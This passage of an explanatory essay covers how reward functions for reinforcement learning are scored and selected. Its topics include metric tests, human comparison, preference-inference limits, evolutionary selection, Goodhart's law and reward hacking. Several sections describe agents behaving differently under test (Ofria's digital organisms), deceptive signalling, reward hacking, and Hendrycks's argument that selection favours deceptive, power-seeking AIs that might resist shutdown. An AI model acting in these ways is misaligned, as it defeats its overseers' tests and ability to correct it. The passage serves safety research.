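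It is less clear that people gave better scores than the metrics did. The human version replaced both the score and the written feedback that GPT-4 used to revise the code. In the Gran Turismo study, a person's comments made a large difference even though a model did all the scoring, so the improvement here could also have come mainly from the comments. Training took so long that each result rests on only two random seeds.

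Chang and colleagues, whose R2E system selects reward functions by task metric, call REvolve's human feedback costly. In a REvolve search, ten evaluators per generation each compared 20 pairs of videos, which made 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. Watching all the videos would take roughly 27 hours. Training the driving agents took about 50 hours per generation, or about two weeks in total, on 16 high-end graphics processors, so at this scale human viewing was not the main delay.

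### When a test is easier to write than a reward

The best reply to the objection is that a test only has to recognise success, whereas a reward function has to lead a learner to it. Eureka's test for opening a cabinet only checks whether the door's position is above 0.39. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on this task, agents scored 0.00 when rewarded only for success, 0.12 with the expert's reward function, 0.38 with Eureka's and 1.00 with R2E's. Eureka and R2E both used the test to choose between candidate reward functions and passed its results to the language model as feedback, but the agents learned from the reward functions that the model wrote. The experts who designed the benchmark managed to write the test but not a good reward function, which suggests that the test is easier to write.

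The door task in Hazra and colleagues' experiments shows the same difference. Their metric depends only on when the door opened. The score is 1 if the door opens within 50 steps, falls steadily to 0.5 at 400 steps, and is 0 for failure. The expert's reward function has terms for the distance between palm and handle, the angle of the hinge and the speed of the joints, plus bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 as the door opens wider. Somebody had to guess how much each should count, and the evaluators ranked the resulting agent last.

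A metric can be more useful than a reward function that looks like it. For driving, both contain a target speed and a distance from the intended path, yet people preferred agents produced by a search guided by the metric to agents trained on the expert's reward function. Hazra and colleagues had also used the metric to choose the weights in the expert's reward function. Equal weights scored 0.603, and the best combination they tried scored 0.653. These results are strong evidence against the claim that a usable metric makes the search unnecessary.

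A written test also scales better than human comparison. REvolve used 1,400 comparisons to judge 112 candidates, or 12.5 per candidate. Eureka used 29 short tests to judge 11,600 candidates, which would have required 145,000 comparisons at REvolve's rate. A written test reduces only the work of judging, since every candidate still needs a training run.

### Opening a door and driving considerately

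These replies work best when success is a simple physical fact that a sensor can detect, such as whether a door is open. Considerate driving has no comparable measurement. It depends on whether the car leaves room for a cyclist, brakes early enough not to alarm the driver behind, and lets someone merge when traffic is heavy. Anyone designing a metric for it would have to list such things and decide how to trade them off, which is most of the work of writing the reward function.

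Hazra and colleagues' driving metric shows how hard it is to do without human judgement. It covers collisions, speed and distance from the path but leaves out smoothness, although smooth driving was in the instructions to GPT-4 and the expert's reward function penalised jerky steering. When they trained new agents in heavier traffic, the metric also gave similar scores to two drivers that no observer would have thought nearly equal. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps and scored 0.75, while REvolve's agent lasted 135 steps on average and scored 0.68.

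A metric can miss things in simpler tasks too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the Eureka paper that a metric may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks may have none. They trained a humanoid using a person's plain-language comments in place of automatic feedback, then asked 20 students to compare it with one trained on the best ordinary Eureka reward function. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which had a safer and steadier gait, even though the metric was speed and it was slower.

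The objection is mostly wrong about the robot that only has to open a door, but mostly right about the considerate driver. A robot that has to open the door without startling anyone in the next room is more like the driver. Many real tasks combine both kinds of requirement. A search could use a written test to reject cars that crash, then ask people to compare the few that remain. For an animal in a changing ecosystem, Bailey argues that no single correct measure exists, so even a patient designer could not write one down.

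### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

If people can't state what they want, a program might try to infer it from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this has a limit. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants as a reward function R and how the person pursues it as a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains a person's policy π if p(R) = π.

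Consider an invented example in which someone eats a biscuit whenever the tin is within reach.

| Reward function | Planner | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for eating, 0 for not eating | Takes the action with the highest reward | Keep the tin full |
| −1 for eating, 0 for not eating | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Hide the tin |
| 0 for everything | Eats biscuits whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |
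| A little for taste, more for health | Sensible, but weak when food is in reach | Put the tin on a high shelf |

All four pairs of planner and reward function predict exactly the same behaviour. By the theorem, such pairs always exist, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do. Whatever an assistant does based on a guess, there is therefore some reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the assistant's regret is at least half the worst possible.

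Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't rescue the method. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour can be run to obtain the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into one of the first three rows of the table. Hence

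K(any of the first three pairs) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where c is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few characters, just as two minus signs cancel. So a preference for simplicity can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to scores based on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. PPAC assumes that the expert's demonstrations are better than the weaker agent's, so if an expert driver habitually follows other cars too closely, PPAC will give a good score to a reward function that encourages this. Methods that fit a reward function to preferences assume that people usually choose the option with the higher return. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they can't be derived from observation alone.

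The theorem doesn't apply to the cabinet test, because the person who writes the test states the goal directly, or to scoring by survival, which doesn't involve inferring anyone's wishes. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that people must judge every candidate. A few assumptions might be enough. For example, if we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random, we can rule out the reversed explanation of the biscuits.

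Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect that the sensible explanation, like the one in the last row, is more complex than the others, but they do not prove it. A full account would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about which choices are irrational. But these reasons show only that the sensible explanation is long. It could still be among the shortest that fit if human behaviour comes from something like goals pursued imperfectly.

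One can also object that the same argument would rule out useful laws in physics. Physicists find such laws even though a "law" that simply lists everything that happens would also explain the history of the universe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an assistant needs to know which part of someone's behaviour is a goal and which is a mistake. The four explanations of the biscuits differ on this, although any of them is good enough for predicting what the person will do next.

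The remaining hope is that a judge model has already picked up the necessary assumptions from human writing. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes how this could go well or badly. A program can't take text at face value, because text is also behaviour and can be dishonest, as a politician's speech may be. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases teach the program how to interpret unlabelled text, including psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that the program goes wrong on cases the labels don't cover.

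LEARN-Opt's success in writing metrics from a short description fits the optimistic case, but in its tasks, such as running fast, what people want hardly conflicts with what they do. Considerate driving would be a harder test because many drivers who value courtesy still tailgate when they are late.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The biscuit eater might approve of the high shelf, which would be evidence that eating from the tin is partly a lapse. This could reduce the number of assumptions a program needs, but someone would still have to decide when approval is the better guide, since people also approve of things out of politeness or habit.

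## What survival and reproduction capture and what they miss

Scoring by survival requires no written metric, but the simulated world then determines which reward functions count as good. The score can reflect only qualities that affect how many offspring an agent leaves in that world.

Some useful qualities do change that number. Simulations by Kanagawa and Doya and by Bailey produced rewards that led agents to eat, give up a deadly habit and, in some populations, keep moving. Cooperation is harder to explain, because helping another agent leaves the helper worse off.

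### When selection favours helping

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 how a tendency to help can spread despite its cost. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping if

r × b > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness. A gene that makes its carrier helpful can gain overall if the recipient is likely to carry it too.

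Relatedness depends only on genes that vary within a breeding population, not on the total share of DNA that two animals have in common. In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point by noting that chimpanzees share 95% of a person's genes. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, because each has a 50% chance of sharing any variant the other carries. A stranger who is no more similar to the helper than average has a relatedness of zero.

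Suppose an agent has enough food to raise one more offspring, and a neighbour could raise three with the same food. If the neighbour is a sibling, r × b is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. That is more than the one offspring the agent gives up, so selection favours giving the food away. If the neighbour is a stranger, r is 0, so r × b is 0 however many offspring the stranger could raise, and selection favours keeping the food.

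An experiment with cannibalistic insects supports the rule. According to SciTechDaily, Volker Rudolf, Mike Boots and other biologists found that Indian meal moths evolved less selfish behaviour in living conditions that made them meet their siblings more often.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* builds the same idea into a reward function. Each agent has a string of genes, and h is the fraction of positions at which two agents' genes match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the opponent b. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so selfish learners tend not to cooperate. With the added term, cooperating changes an agent's reward by hb − c, so the agent does better by cooperating whenever hb > c.

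In one experiment, 64 agents played against each other, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants each. They could recognise individual opponents but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above c/b, as the formula predicts. Without the added term, they never cooperated. In another experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart. The researchers put them in eight groups of eight identical agents, with more links inside groups than between them. Cooperation became more common as the links between groups became rarer and as the benefit grew relative to the cost.

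These experiments show that the agents learned to maximise the reward they received. No agent died or reproduced, so the results don't show whether selection would produce such a reward. The similarity h also gives higher values than Hamilton's r. Two random strings of two-variant genes match at half their positions on average, so these agents give an average stranger the same weight that Hamilton's rule gives a sibling.

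For worlds with births and deaths, the study proposes three rewards that it has not yet tested. The longevity reward gives 1 point per step for each genotype still alive, however many copies there are. The replication reward counts births minus deaths, and the combined reward counts living agents at every step, as in Abrantes and colleagues' work. All three give more weight to closer relatives. An invented example with identical agents shows how much the rewards can differ. Each history starts with one agent and lasts 100 steps, and the totals are undiscounted.

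| History | Longevity | Replication | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent lives throughout | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 agents live for 99 steps, then all but one die | 100 | 0 | 4,951 |
| One agent lives for 99 steps, then there are 50 | 100 | 49 | 149 |

The longevity reward gives the three histories equal scores, the replication reward favours the late population boom, and the combined reward favours the early one. "Survival and reproduction" therefore covers several criteria, and someone has to choose between them.

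### Rewards that survive equally well

A high survival score shows only that a reward function was good enough for its environment. In Kanagawa and Doya's study, some prey survived with a positive reward for seeing predators and others with a negative one, so the score can't be used to tell which reward is correct.

In an easy enough world, a reward function can succeed without teaching the agent anything. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) demonstrated this with the video game Pong, though the researchers scored agents by goals they had chosen and not by survival. They divided the screen into three regions, one behind the opponent's paddle, one between the paddles and one behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward function gave either 0 or 1 while the ball was in a given region, so there were eight possible functions.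 The researchers trained agents on these functions and repeatedly eliminated the worst functions for each of three goals, which were winning, losing and keeping the ball in play.

When the goal was to lose at Pong, the reward function that ranked highest gave 0 everywhere. Its agent learned nothing, and an agent that has learned nothing loses at Pong. A reward of 1 everywhere also did well, for the same reason.

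Survival can also be a poor test of a reward function when the environment is easy. Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, an early artificial ecosystem, had plenty of food and mates and no barriers. Its first successful species ran straight ahead, always wanting to eat and to mate. Ars Electronica (1993) calls these creatures "frenetic joggers" and says they ran into food and each other often enough to survive and reproduce. A reward function that taught careful foraging would have had little chance to show its advantages there.

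Selection also acts on whole agents, so a costly trait can survive because it is attached to a useful one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. In one case, organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers raised the cost of producing it, most populations soon stopped making it, but some consistently carried on. Their genes for the substance often overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one was likely to damage the other. Likewise, a reward function may survive with a harmful term because its other terms make up for it, as happened when Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved a reward for eating poison.

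### Parasites and cannibals

Selection favours whatever helps agents survive and reproduce in the simulated world, including behaviour the designer never meant to encourage. Kanagawa and Doya's prey evolved a liking for pitfalls because food was left around the pitfalls. The designer's oversight was more obvious in PolyWorld, where for a while Yaeger got only populations of "indolent cannibals", which stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them and ate them. Yaeger's page *Polyworld Movies* explains that children were an excellent source of food because each was born with a good supply of energy, none of which its parents had to provide.

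Suppose mating used 5 units of a parent's energy and each newborn started with 50. A parent that ate some of its children would gain 45 units from each one, and the surviving children could inherit the habit. If parents had to supply the 50 units themselves, eating a child could at best return the energy they had used.

The cannibals began to worry Yaeger, but they passed the test of survival because they found enough energy, reproduced and persisted. Only a person with some other idea of what the agents should be doing could recognise a problem.

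Unwelcome strategies can also appear without such an oversight. Lehman and colleagues describe how Thomas Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra, his world of self-copying programs, before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies emerged the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Other programs then evolved to steal processor time from the parasites. Some cooperated by running parts of each other's code, and cheats evolved that took advantage of them. A simple rule about copying produced this impressive variety, but it favoured both cooperation and theft.

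Evolution can even exploit features that nobody thought of as part of the world. In another case in the collection, Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit to distinguish two frequencies. It worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature, and it depended on components that were not connected to the main circuit. Thompson scored the circuit on how well it distinguished the frequencies, but reward functions that evolve in a simulator could come to depend on the simulator's quirks in the same way.

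### Organisms that played dead

An experimenter can add a test to remove an unwanted trait, but selection then favours organisms that pass the test. Charles Ofria discovered this while studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to stop their copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

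The organisms' copying rates stayed constant at first, then started to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. In the normal environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms' behaviour in the test environment to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

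The test removed mutants that were fast while being tested, so the only fast mutants left were those that happened to stop during the test, without any organism planning it.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them with probability p had a 1 − p chance of looking slow in the test and a p chance of copying itself quickly afterwards. The chance of both is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

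These organisms were tiny programs, yet they ended up with much the same policy as the selective liar in Byrnes's argument, which lies only where there is no check. Behaving differently under test therefore doesn't require intelligence or an intention to deceive. Random inputs removed the cue that distinguished the test, but organisms could still pass by luck.

### Honesty towards outsiders

Some qualities that people care about, such as honesty towards strangers, don't affect how many offspring an agent has, or reduce the number. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison. Both were marked by red lights, and the robots could tell food from poison only from close by. Each robot also had a blue light. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was.

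Competing robots behaved differently. In some cases, once robots treated a blue light as a sign of food, their rivals evolved to shine blue beside the poison. In other experiments, robots lit up at the food but stopped behind it, where the others could not see the light. These robots were selected for finding food, but selecting for offspring would create the same incentive. Under Hamilton's rule, a signaller's relatedness to a stranger is zero, so selection works against any honest signal that reduces the signaller's own reproduction.

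Honesty can still evolve if it benefits the honest agent. If agents meet repeatedly, remember who has lied and refuse to deal with liars, telling the truth can lead to more offspring. This effect depends on repeated meetings and memory, so selection would not favor honesty toward someone the agent will never meet again.

### The agent's own welfare

An agent's welfare, if it has any, also matters to a survival score only through its effect on offspring. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, investigated why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They looked for the reward functions that made simulated agents most successful, using the form

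f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the objective reward, which is 1 at the food, −1 at poison and 0 elsewhere. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, so the second term measures how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected. The third term compares the reward with ρ, the agent's aspiration level. The researchers tried many weights and aspiration levels and scored each agent by its total objective reward over its lifetime.

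The table compares a standard agent, which receives only the first term, with one that receives only the third. Each agent's total for its own reward follows from the weights that Dubey and colleagues list.

| World (7 × 7 grid) | Objective total, standard agent | Objective total, comparing agent | Own reward, standard agent | Own reward, comparing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 2,097 | 397 | −61 |
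| Agent lands somewhere random after reaching the food | 383 | 772 | 268 | 73 |
| Agent can stay, but the food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 336 | −366 |

The comparing agent did much better in all three worlds, but in two of them its own rewards added up to less than zero. The negative rewards made it explore. With an aspiration level of 0.9, it received one on every empty square, so the squares it had visited soon had lower estimated values than those it had not, and it kept moving until it found the food. The standard agent received zero reward on every empty square and had to rely on chance to find the food.

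Too much dissatisfaction was harmful. On a larger grid, the comparing agent began to avoid the food because the environment moved it away after each visit, and it had learned to assign very negative values to the places where it might land. Adding the expectation term prevented this and raised its objective total from about 103 to 130. Too little dissatisfaction was also a problem. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would get a small positive reward on every empty square and probably never find the food. Dubey and colleagues found that the most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy.

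As a simplifying assumption, the researchers call an agent happy when its own reward is high. A negative reward amounts to suffering only if zero means feeling neutral, and subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy earns the most over a fixed lifetime. They also measured objective reward rather than offspring. Even so, the experiments show how a search could select dissatisfied agents without anyone intending it. If a reward function's effect on an agent's welfare matters, evaluators have to measure it separately.

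### Self-preservation and copying

A survival score also favours qualities that people may not want. A reward function scores well only if it leads its agents to stay alive and reproduce, but a robot that opens doors doesn't need to reproduce and should let people switch it off.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to the whole AI industry. Natural selection acts on systems that compete and vary, and companies and armed forces are competing to use AI. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may persist better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the same argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can have these traits without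 ill will. For example, an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

One objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people decide which AI systems to copy. Lehman and colleagues distinguish natural selection, in which organisms compete for resources with no set goal, from artificial selection, in which a breeder chooses the parents. Companies can withdraw models that misbehave, which is closer to breeding. Breeders have produced many docile animals. The argument is strongest where competition leaves a company little choice, such as when customers prefer a more effective model to a more obedient one. Hendrycks doesn't consider the outcome inevitable and suggests designing AI agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

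Scoring reward functions by survival deliberately gives up the control that a breeder has. The resulting agents might still not value their own existence. Selection can give an animal with no concept of death an aversion to injury and a liking for food that may be enough to keep it alive. But an agent that can plan ahead might work out that it can't eat after someone switches it off. It would then have a reason to resist shutdown, even though its reward function has no term for survival.

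Selection for copying can also make reward functions harder to improve. In early experiments on evolving programs, the programs accumulated useless code. Mutations in this code did no harm, so longer programs were more likely to have intact offspring, but they also took longer to run and adapted more slowly. When researchers let a population of digital organisms evolve its own mutation rate, the rate fell to zero, which helped in the short run but prevented later improvement. Reward functions that evolve as whole programs, as in *Habitats*, could develop the same problems.

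### The dispute over human evolution

Evolution was a long search that scored reward functions by reproduction. Humans are its best-known product, and people disagree about how well it worked. Yudkowsky argues that evolution selected for the number of gene copies an organism leaves but did not produce people who care about that number. People enjoy sugar even when it harms their health, and they have sex with birth control. They have these drives because eating and sex used to correlate with having descendants.

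Yudkowsky gives several reasons why evolution didn't make people want to spread their genes. Brains that learned from rewards existed long before brains that could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't foresee that eating fat now will help a child survive the winter, but it can learn to get more of what tastes good. When humans began to reason, they used reasoning to satisfy the drives they already had, and evolution could not redesign the whole system as an engineer might. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. An agent that cares only about its genes is possible in principle, and with enough time evolution might produce one.

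If this account is right, a reward function can score very well on survival while its agents pursue something that only correlates with survival. Their behaviour may then change when conditions change, as human behaviour did after the invention of contraceptives.

Critics reply that evolution is a poor analogy for training AI. Evolution shaped the brain's reward system, but it couldn't control the experiences each person learned from or correct a reward that had encouraged the wrong thing. AI developers can choose the training data, decide which actions to reward and step in when something goes wrong. They can also revise a system within months, whereas evolution typically needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable change in a mammal. Defenders of the analogy answer that calendar time is misleading, because an AI may do as much step-by-step thinking during a few months of training as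 a person does in 50 years.

The critics' reply is a reasonable defence of training in which people closely supervise the rewards, but not of scoring by survival, which has the structure they criticise. The analogy with evolution becomes stronger as a simulation relies less on human judgement.

A different view is that evolved drives have succeeded in promoting survival and reproduction. Animals in millions of species mostly seek food, avoid predators and care for their young, and there are more than eight billion people despite birth control. On this view, many separate drives are a strength, because an animal that tried to maximise its descendants directly would get feedback far too late. Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring, so they could not learn from experience how to choose a good mate. Inborn preferences work because evolution has already eliminated most of the bad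 ones.

But this success looks greater than it was, because we can examine only the survivors. Many animals died because their rewards led them into harmful behavior, and most vertebrate species become extinct within about a million years. Kanagawa and Doya's tables have the same bias, since they leave out the populations that died. These failures don't show that good reward functions are hard to design, because evolution uses trial and error even on problems that an engineer would find easy.

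Both sides can accept that human drives have produced a great many descendants and that they also lead people to limit their families when contraception is available. For someone choosing a reward function, it matters more that reproductive success was never the designer's measure. Yudkowsky is glad that people love music and learning for their own sake and don't care only about their genes, though by the standard of reproduction these loves are side effects.

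### Whether selection would produce human-like social drives

Some people hope that a search modelled on evolution could give AI agents drives such as compassion and a sense of fairness. Sceptics argue that these drives suited people who lived in small, highly social groups of hunter-gatherers. People usually seek revenge because they feel a strong desire for it, not because they calculate that a vengeful reputation is useful. An AI that designs solar cells would need neither that desire nor a sense of fairness. People's social drives also vary widely in strength, and people with unusual ones can still be highly competent. A search that rewards competence might therefore produce very different drives, or none that concern other people.

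Others think that human social life depends on fewer inborn drives. They see the most important as a general motivation to explore and gain control over one's surroundings, which any capable agent would need in a complex world. Combined with learning about other minds, this motivation could explain why people seek status, and anger combined with planning could explain revenge. If so, a search would have to find only a few drives, and many familiar social motives would develop through learning.

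They also disagree about whether such drives would extend to people. Byrnes warned that agents that evolve among other AIs might care only about AIs. Optimists reply that the simulations could include realistic humans, and that people easily see animals and even objects as having minds. But recognising a mind doesn't guarantee concern for it, since many people treat pets as companions while others run factory farms.

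Despite these differences, the two sides agree that empathy depends partly on its own inborn mechanisms, and that an agent could be highly capable without it. Scoring by survival can therefore select for capable agents without selecting for kind ones. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would favour empathy only where helping others benefits the agent or its relatives. To produce concern for people, the simulation would need people, or convincing copies of them, whose wellbeing affects how many offspring the agents leave.

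## Whether a score holds up when candidates are selected by it

A score that is higher for better reward functions on average can still be misleading for the candidate a search selects. The search keeps the candidate with the highest score. That score may be high because the reward function is good, because its training run was lucky, or because its agent exploits a flaw in the measure. Trying more candidates gives the search more chances to find a good reward function, but also more chances to find a lucky run or an exploited flaw. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

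### The best of sixteen

In the simplest case, the only error in the scores is random. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. A search scores 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. Scores vary more than true quality does, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's score averages about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.25.

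| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 2.59 |

Selection is worthwhile here because the winner is much better than an average candidate and keeps improving as the search grows. But the winner's score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is, and the gap between score and quality widens from 0.73 with four candidates to 1.83 with 128. If the error comes from luck in a training run, retraining the winner with a new random seed gives a score that averages 1.25, because the new run's luck did not affect which candidate was chosen.

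Experiments by Booth and colleagues seem to include a real example of a selected result shrinking when it was tested again. They trained agents on 107 reward functions with several learning algorithms, ten times each, and looked for the reward function whose results differed most between two algorithms. Agents trained on that function averaged 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm (DDQN) and 107 under another (A2C). They then ran the same test 30 more times. The ranges they report for the new runs are centred on about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference remained but had shrunk by almost half.

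The same effect can occur in current searches. The success rates that Li and colleagues report for ARBO and the five methods they compared it with are the winning candidates' scores from single runs. They retrained the winning reward functions with five new seeds, but used those runs only for training curves. In their traffic task, a candidate's score is the average delay in the best of its 40 training episodes, so the search selects the best episode for each candidate and then the best candidate. In the power-grid task, the agents do not train on the 16 test scenarios, but the search chooses reward functions by their average score on them. All six methods had the same number of candidates, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the success rates.

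### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal example, a larger search always finds a better winner. Extreme errors can take away even that. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error, and consider only candidates that score at least t. They prove two results about what happens to the average true quality of these candidates as t rises, assuming in both that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean:

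- **Light-tailed error.** If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 and V has no upper limit, then 𝔼[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.
- **Heavy-tailed error.** If X has a heavy tail, and a sufficiently heavier one than V, then 𝔼[V | U ≥ t] approaches 𝔼[V].

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The proof uses a slightly stricter condition. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, but the normal distribution is not. When a score's error is heavy-tailed, a candidate with an extremely high score most likely has ordinary quality and one enormous error. As the score increases without bound, the candidates that reach it become no better than candidates picked at random.

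Suppose a robot is scored by the distance it runs, and one reward function in 50 teaches the agent to trigger a simulator fault. The fault throws the agent between a hundred metres and thousands of kilometres, always farther than any agent can run in the time allowed. A search with 16 candidates has a 72% chance of containing no such reward function, in which case it picks a good runner. A search with 128 candidates has a 92% chance of containing at least one, and it then picks whichever agent the simulator threw farthest, however badly that agent runs. The larger search is therefore likely to give a worse result.

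A bounded metric limits this problem. A success rate, for example, lies between 0 and 1, so no single error can be larger than 1. But bounds can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards are bounded, so that a ruinous loss is penalized no more than a large one.

Even a light-tailed error can make selection fail if its size depends on quality. In another of their examples, true quality is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with a quality between −1 and 1, and the score is exact for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but a candidate is still far more likely to reach a score of 5 through mediocre quality and a large error than through a true quality of 5. The winners' true quality will hardly ever be above 1, however high the search pushes the score. Something similar could happen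 in a reward search if mediocre agents behave erratically and good ones consistently.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the rewards that two language reward models, one small and one medium-sized, gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. They then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Most of the results fitted light tails, though one set was ambiguous. Yet other researchers had already found that optimising a language model too strongly for such a reward makes its answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. They did not test simulator metrics such as distance, where one physics fault can produce a huge number.

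### Hackable rewards

Luck is only one source of error. A measure can also be wrong about particular kinds of behaviour, in the same way every time. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define precisely when such a fault could matter. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward function and J₂(π) its return under a proxy, the reward function used in its place. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

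J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some switch that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes gives two outcomes the same score when the owner prefers one of them, but it never scores the worse outcome higher.

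This second proxy fails once robots can act randomly. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point from the proxy and 1 from the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the owner, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A pair of reward functions is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if the two rank every policy identically or one ranks all policies equally. The same condition applies when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, are considered. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and reward functions that depend only on the current step.

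For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor indifferent between all the policies. An outer loop chooses from a finite set, such as 128 trained agents, so a simplified score could in principle be safe for that choice. But the guarantee holds only for those agents, and each new batch of candidates adds behaviour that the proxy may rank wrongly. Nobody can check whether the proxy reverses the true ranking of two agents without knowing the true reward.

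A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking. Candidate B in the food example is hackable because it ranks pacing back and forth above eating three meals, yet its agent eats as often as possible. Some reversals also hardly matter because the agent is very unlikely to discover the behaviour involved. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, whose reward function would give it no credit for solving climate change. Their definition still counts such reversals the same as any other.

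### When more optimisation lowers the true return

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true return. They generated many small environments, including grids, cliffs and random networks of states. In each, they drew a true reward function at random, made a series of proxies that resembled it less and less, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate for reward functions written by language models.

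Their explanation represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The expected return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, with the rewards as weights. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly in that direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Inside the region, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true return if the angle between the two reward functions is less than 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches a side, training can only move it along that side, which may lower the true return.

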